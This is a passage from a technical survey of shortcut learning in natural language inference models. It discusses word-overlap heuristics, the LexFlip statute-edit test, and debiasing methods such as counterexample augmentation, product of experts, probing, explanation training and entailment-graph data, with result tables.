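Word overlap may have contributed to the false entailments, since BM25 selected the passages by shared words, but RefNLI doesn't separate that effect from the mismatch in context. The test also overstates how often these errors occur in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues sampled only pairs for which a RoBERTa classifier had already predicted entailment or contradiction, and only from pages that were probably irrelevant. T5 may have done worse than Gemini partly because it was trained on data similar to RoBERTa's and makes similar mistakes.

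### Changing one word of a law

The alternative to NLI is often a similarity score, which can depend far more on shared words. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) made 373 small edits to French sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), which turns a duty into an option. The original and edited sentences had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.93.

Baral scored each original sentence s against itself, its edited version s′ and an unrelated sentence u from the same statutes. The result is a margin:

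margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

Here m is the score averaged over the test set. A margin of 1 means the edit gets the same score as an unrelated sentence, and a margin of 0 means the edit doesn't change the score at all.

| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Prompted model (deepseek-chat) | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
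| Shared tokens (Jaccard) | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE sentence vectors | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

The seven embedding and BERTScore measures had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, lower than the margin for a plain comparison of tokens. The NLI classifier did far better. It evidently doesn't just count shared words, because its score fell by about two thirds when almost all the words stayed the same.

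The NLI score is the lower of the entailment scores for the two directions. Both matter because a law that requires something normally also permits it, so "must" can entail "may" but not the reverse. In one direction alone, the margins were 0.424 and 0.473. Requiring entailment in both directions suits a simplified law, which should mean the same as the original. It would be too strict for summaries, where a more general statement is often acceptable. Pair B would fail because going public doesn't entail holding an IPO.

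Every sentence entails itself, but the classifier gave pairs of identical sentences an average entailment probability of only 0.780. The probability reached 0.99 for just 1.3% of these pairs. A checking system that used this classifier would miss entailments even between exact copies.

*LexFlip* has no reworded sentences with the same meaning, so it doesn't test whether a checker accepts harmless rewording. A measure that reacted strongly to *any* change of wording would also get a high margin. A fair control would replace *doit* with *est tenu de* (is required to), which should leave the score high. Baral acknowledges this gap and notes that the edits, such as removing a negation, resemble contrasts in NLI training data. He assigned the labels by definition, without asking lawyers to check them.

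NLI did less well on a separate set of 297 simplified insurance clauses. Its scores correlated at 0.395 with law students' ratings of how well the clauses preserved legal meaning, compared with 0.482 for one BERTScore variant, 0.641 for the difference in length alone and 0.755 for the prompted model. Length did well partly because the students deducted a point for each error, and the most common error was leaving something out.

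The prompted language model's margin depended heavily on its instructions. Its main prompt deducted one point per error, so a clause with its meaning reversed could still score well, and edited sentences averaged 6.69 out of 10. In a comparison of prompts, the margin was 0.421 with instructions close to the students' and 0.687 with a bare instruction that left out the list of error types, which put the language model slightly ahead of the NLI classifier on the same edits.

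## Training and prompting methods against the shortcut

A developer can make a model rely less on shared words by rewording the prompt or by training the model differently. Researchers call such training debiasing. A good method raises accuracy on pairs where the shortcut fails, such as the non-entailed pairs in HANS, without lowering it elsewhere. The entailed pairs in HANS and an ordinary test such as MultiNLI show whether accuracy fell elsewhere.

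### Adding counterexamples

MultiNLI contains very few non-entailed pairs with full overlap, so an obvious remedy is to add some. The easiest way is to generate them with a program like the one used for HANS. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) remark in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* that training on similar examples makes HANS easy to solve. But a model can do well this way by learning what HANS sentences look like. According to Min and colleagues, when McCoy and colleagues trained on such examples, the improvement carried over to another word-overlap test only for sentences about as long as those in HANS.

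Min and colleagues made their counterexamples from sentences in MultiNLI. A program took a hypothesis such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", swapped the subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the new pair neutral. Some of the new sentences were odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and some labels were wrong, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller also met the buyer.

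The team trained BERT on MultiNLI plus 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs, with 15 runs for each amount. With 1,215 added pairs, average accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, average accuracy on the same HANS pairs was 71%.

But accuracy on the entailed pairs in the same part of HANS fell from 96% to 77%. Averaged over both labels, accuracy rose by 13 points, from 62% to 75%. Much of the 45-point gain on non-entailed pairs therefore comes from the model answering "non-entailment" more often.

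The same comparison shows whether the model learned anything about constructions the new pairs did not target. The averages here are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Construction | Non-entailed pairs | Entailed pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| Relative clause | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunction | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
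| Passive | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |

BERT clearly improved on prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which supports the view that it already had some knowledge of syntax but needed training that required it. It got worse on passives, possibly because it learned that swapped nouns mean non-entailment, which is wrong for "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". It also made little progress on HANS's subsequence part. Accuracy there rose from 5% to 23% on non-entailed pairs but fell from 99% to 85% on entailed ones, so the average rose only from 52% to 54%.

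Two variations suggest why the added pairs helped. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label gave no reliable improvement, so scrambling words alone does not teach a model that word order matters. Keeping MultiNLI's original premise and swapping only the hypothesis raised accuracy to 44%, well short of 73%. The original premise usually contains different words from the hypothesis, so many of those pairs were probably not exceptions to the overlap heuristic.

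Training examples that swap subjects and objects would do little to help with pair A, "Norvale Electric opened a plant in Ohio" and "Norvale electrified a plant in Ohio", because the company and the plant keep their roles. A more suitable example would pair the premise "Norvale Digital opened an archive" with the hypothesis "Norvale digitised an archive", labelled neutral. The training data would also need entailed examples, such as the premise "Norvale Digital completed the digitisation of an archive" with the same hypothesis. Otherwise the model could learn another shortcut, that similar word forms signal non-entailment.

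Pair B, in which a company's IPO entails that it went public, would require the opposite kind of training example, entailed pairs with different wording. A few hundred of these could make a model more likely to use what it has already learned about IPOs, but they could teach it few new facts.

### Product of experts

A developer can also leave the data alone and give the existing exceptions more influence. The method known as product of experts does this with two models. A small bias model sees only features of the shortcut, such as the share of the hypothesis's words found in the premise. The main model, for example BERT, reads both sentences in full. In the simplest version, the developer trains the bias model first and freezes it, then trains the main model on the product of their probabilities:

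p(y | x) ∝ p_bias(y) · p_main(y | x)

Here x is the sentence pair, y is a label, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be divided by their sum to give probabilities.

Suppose that for pair A, with neutral and contradiction merged, the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.7. The products are 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for entailment and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for non-entailment. Dividing by their sum, 0.66, gives about 0.95 and 0.05. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability:

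| Correct label | Penalty, main model alone | Penalty, product |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entailment (as in pair A) | 1.20 | 3.09 |
| Entailment | 0.36 | 0.05 |

An example's influence on the main model depends on the slope of this penalty. With two labels, the size of the slope with respect to the difference between the main model's two scores is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. For the main model alone, that is 0.70 if non-entailment is correct and 0.30 if entailment is. With the product, the values are 0.95 and 0.05. An exception like pair A therefore has about 21 times as much influence as a pair that fits the shortcut, up from 2.3 times. The exception's influence grows by only about a third, so most of the change comes from the reduced influence of pairs that can already be classified correctly from overlap.

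Counts from MultiNLI show how adding a bias model removes the reward for the shortcut. About 89 of every 100 full-overlap pairs are entailed. If the main model starts at 0.5 for each label, ordinary training pushes it towards entailment with a total force of 89 × 0.5 = 44.5 and away from it with 11 × 0.5 = 5.5. If a bias model already supplies the probability of 0.89, the two forces become 89 × 0.11 and 11 × 0.89, which both equal 9.79. The main model can then no longer lower its loss by favouring entailment whenever the words match, and has to learn what separates the exceptions from the other pairs.

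At test time, the developer uses the main model without the bias model. Keeping the bias model would apply the overlap rule to every answer again, and in the example would raise the probability of entailment from 0.70 to 0.95. The main model alone still predicts entailment for pair A at 0.70, so training has to bring that probability below 0.5.

Clark and colleagues compared this product with three alternatives on BERT. The simplest weights each training example by 1 minus the probability the bias model assigns to the correct label. In the example, pair A gets a weight of 0.9, but it would get 0.1 if the correct label were entailment.

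| Training method | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Weighted examples | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Product with learned trust | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Product with learned trust and a penalty | 66.2% | 84.0% |

The product of experts gained 5.5 points on HANS and lost 1.3 on MultiNLI, and the simpler weighting method did better on both. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between training runs, so gaps of a point or two between methods may be due to chance.

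"Learned trust" means the main model learns how much to rely on the bias model for each example. It addresses a weakness of the plain product, which assumes that the shortcut and the remaining evidence are independent once the label is known. On an artificial dataset that broke this assumption, the main model overcorrected, giving the label suggested by the planted cue an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give it 33%. The penalty in the last row keeps the main model from ignoring the bias model altogether. The team chose the penalty's strength using the test set, so that score may be too favourable.

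He, Zha and Wang (2019) independently arrived at the same product in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. In their analysis, the main model learns nothing from an example if the bias model is certain of the correct label, and learns from it as usual if the bias model is undecided. The method therefore needs some exceptions in the training data, because the main model would have nothing to learn from if the shortcut solved every pair perfectly.

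A bias model built on overlap features raised the BERT classifier's F1 score for non-entailment on the overlap part of HANS from 7.8 to 70.9. The entailment score also rose, from 67.2 to 77.4, so the improvement did not come merely from predicting non-entailment more often. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7% on MultiNLI and from 90.8% to 86.5% on SNLI.

Two details make it hard to credit the whole improvement to modelling overlap. Debiasing with a model that read only the hypothesis, and so could not measure overlap, gave a higher non-entailment score of 79.8 and lowered the MultiNLI score by only 0.2 points. The overlap features did better on HANS's other two parts, however. The team also trained the debiased BERT for eight epochs and the ordinary one for four, and longer training alone can weaken the bias.

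He, Zha and Wang also tried deleting every training pair that the overlap-based model classified correctly. Accuracy on MultiNLI dropped to 51.7%, and the F1 score for entailment on the overlap part of HANS fell to 10.0. A model evidently learns other things it needs from pairs that fit the shortcut, and without those pairs it learned something close to the shortcut's reverse.

Whether a product of experts would fix the error on pair A depends on what the bias model measures. If it checks only for full overlap, pair A hardly counts as a case of the shortcut, because "electrified" is missing from the premise. Clark and colleagues also gave their bias model distances between word vectors, which could make "Electric" and "electrified" count as a near match. But the training data would still need similar exceptions to the shortcut, and it probably contains few.

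The formula also applies to entailed pairs with few shared words. If the bias model gave such a pair an entailment probability of 0.2 and the main model gave it 0.4, the penalty would rise from 0.92 to 1.95, so the example would gain influence. But the debiasing methods that Rajaee and colleagues tested did little for low-overlap pairs. Reweighting also cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, such as what an IPO is.

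### What debiased models still encode

A model that stops following the overlap rule may still record how much two sentences overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this with a probe in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the vector that BERT uses for classification, whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. Half of the pairs had full overlap, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

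They also measured compression, which shows how easily the probe can extract the answer:

compression = bits needed without the vectors / bits needed with them

Without the vectors, each yes-or-no answer takes one bit. A compression of 4 means that a probe learning from the vectors needs a quarter of a bit per answer on average. A probe that needs many examples to learn scores lower than one that learns from few.

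| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, non-entailed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training on MultiNLI | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts with overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Focal loss with a small BERT as bias model | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Training on MultiNLI made overlap easier to extract. Debiasing made it easier still in all eight debiased models trained on MultiNLI and in all but two of those trained on SNLI.

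The debiased focal loss in the last row weights each example by (1 − p_bias)^γ, where p_bias is the bias model's probability for the correct label. In the pair A example, γ = 1 gives the exception 9 times the weight of a pair that fits the shortcut, and γ = 2 gives it 81 times. As Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4, overlap became easier to extract. This is better evidence than a comparison of different methods because only the debiasing strength changed.

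A model may have to detect full-overlap pairs before it can learn to process them more carefully, which would help explain the result. The probe shows that the information is present, but it affects the answers on HANS less than before. Mendelson and Belinkov say that the increase isn't necessarily bad.

These methods do not remove the information about word overlap that the shortcut relies on. Later fine-tuning on data that rewards overlap could presumably bring the shortcut back, though the study did not test this. The probe counted only exact matches, so it does not show whether debiasing changes how a model represents "Electric" and "electrified".

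### Training and prompting with explanations

Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, trained language models to produce explanations along with their labels, in a form such as "No it is neutral because", followed by a reason. For pair A, which is neutral, the reason could be that "Electric" is part of the company's name and that opening a plant is not the same as electrifying it.

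They fine-tuned T5-3B (three billion parameters) and T0 (11 billion) on a third of the training data from Adversarial NLI and from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations written by crowdworkers. They trained other copies to give only the label. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | T5-3B, label only | T5-3B, explanation | T0, label only | T0, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.7 | 95.1 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
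| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 57.9 | 74.8 | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| SNLI with edited premises | 69.6 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 94.2 | 94.2 | 97.9 | 95.9 |
| HANS, subsequence | 46.3 | 30.3 | 20.5 | 37.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 38.6 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 53.9 |

Explanations helped on Adversarial NLI and on edited SNLI pairs, with no loss on ordinary e-SNLI. They did not help on the overlap part of HANS, where the label-only models already had little room to improve. On the other two parts, T5-3B got worse and T0 got better. Scores as low as 17.1% suggest that the HANS figures cover only non-entailed pairs, since a model that always predicted entailment would score 50% on the full set. On all three parts, T5-3B's label-only scores are within 0.1 points of those the paper lists for a different, earlier model. That may be a copying error, so T0 gives the safer comparison.

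Kavumba and colleagues conclude that explanations keep models from exploiting superficial cues. Their main evidence is a test in which T0 was given only the hypothesis. The label-only version scored 63.7%, while the version with explanations scored 33.1%, no better than guessing. This is good evidence about cues inside the hypothesis, such as negation. But word overlap is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a test that leaves out the premise cannot measure whether a model relies on overlap.

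*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that most earlier studies that trained models on explanations found no improvement on either familiar or unfamiliar data. One system generated an explanation first and predicted the label from it, while another predicted the label and generated the explanation from the same features. Others retrieved existing explanations or generated one for each possible label.

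Kavumba and colleagues instead trained a single large language model to write the label and then the reason. Because the label comes first, the reason cannot guide it when the model answers a new question, so any benefit must come from learning to write reasons during training. The label-only models were just as large, so size alone can't explain the gain, but larger pretrained models may learn better from explanations. The models also trained on other examples from Adversarial NLI, so their gains on that test were on a familiar kind of data.

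Prompting with explanations leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave language models a few explanations written by people and had the models write more for the solved examples in the prompt. The paper reports an improvement of over 6% across five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on eight difficult datasets. The eight include HANS but also tests of quite different weaknesses, so the combined figure does not show how much explanations help against overlap.

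Explanations that a model writes to fit a given label can also justify a bad label. The prompt in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) includes three sample explanations for the model to imitate. In one, the premise is that a man jumps off his skateboard on the top of a cement ramp, and the hypothesis is that he jumps off at the top of a ramp. The label is neutral, and the explanation is that a man can jump off a skateboard without being at the top of a ramp. That is true in general, but the premise places him there, so most readers would choose entailment. The word overlap is 11/12, and a model that learned from this sample might predict entailment too rarely when the words match.

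Explanations suit both constructed pairs best because they can state the missing step, which for pair B is the meaning of "IPO". Training a model to write such explanations could help if it has learned this meaning but does not use it. The HANS results suggest that this training might not stop the model from relying on shared words in pair A.

### Counterfactual pairs from entailment graphs

*Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training data built to reduce attestation bias, a language model's tendency to accept a hypothesis that it has memorized as true.

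The method started with news articles from different outlets about the same events. A program extracted statements that connect two names or things, such as a person and a place, and compared which connecting expressions occurred with the same pairs. From this it built an entailment graph, a collection of rules such as "X was assassinated in Y" entails "X died in Y". The program then replaced X and Y with random names of the right type. For example, it produced the premise "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and the hypothesis "Steve Jobs died in London". Both are false, but the second follows from the first, so remembering facts about Jobs doesn't help a model find the label.

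The team fine-tuned four language models on data from 5,500 entailed and 5,500 non-entailed examples. To measure the bias, they put random connecting expressions into the premises, as McKenna and colleagues had done, and calculated

bias = P(entailment | hypothesis remembered as true) − P(entailment | other hypotheses)

An unbiased model scores 0. The table multiplies the scores by 100 and compares fine-tuning with a prompt whose solved examples include step-by-step reasoning.

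| Model | Original | Reasoning prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Fine-tuning more than halved the bias in every model and always reduced it more than the reasoning prompt did. A model that never predicted entailment would also score 0 on this measure, so ordinary accuracy needs to be checked too. Cheng and colleagues report consistent gains on the original NLI datasets and on versions with the names replaced.

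None of this measures how much a model relies on shared words. The test replaces the expression in the premise but keeps the shared names, so it changes whether the hypothesis follows without deliberately varying the overlap.

The design of the training data could still help indirectly. Entailed and non-entailed examples both repeat the two names, so shared names do not predict the label. In the Steve Jobs pair, the overlap is 4/5, and an unrelated premise about the same man and city could match just as many words. Training on such examples therefore favors comparing the connecting expressions, which is what pair A requires. Random names would also teach the model not to infer what a company did from a name such as "Norvale Electric". But some overlap cue may remain, because an expression often shares words with the ones it entails, as "was elected president of" does with "was president of".

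Pair B is closer to what an entailment graph contains. A rule that "X held its IPO in Y" entails "X went public in Y" would supply the missing inference, and random company names would make it general. However, news about the same company also uses "filed for an IPO" near "went public", so a program that finds rules through shared names could wrongly infer that filing entails going public. A model trained on that rule would get pair B right but would also conclude that a company that had only filed had gone public.
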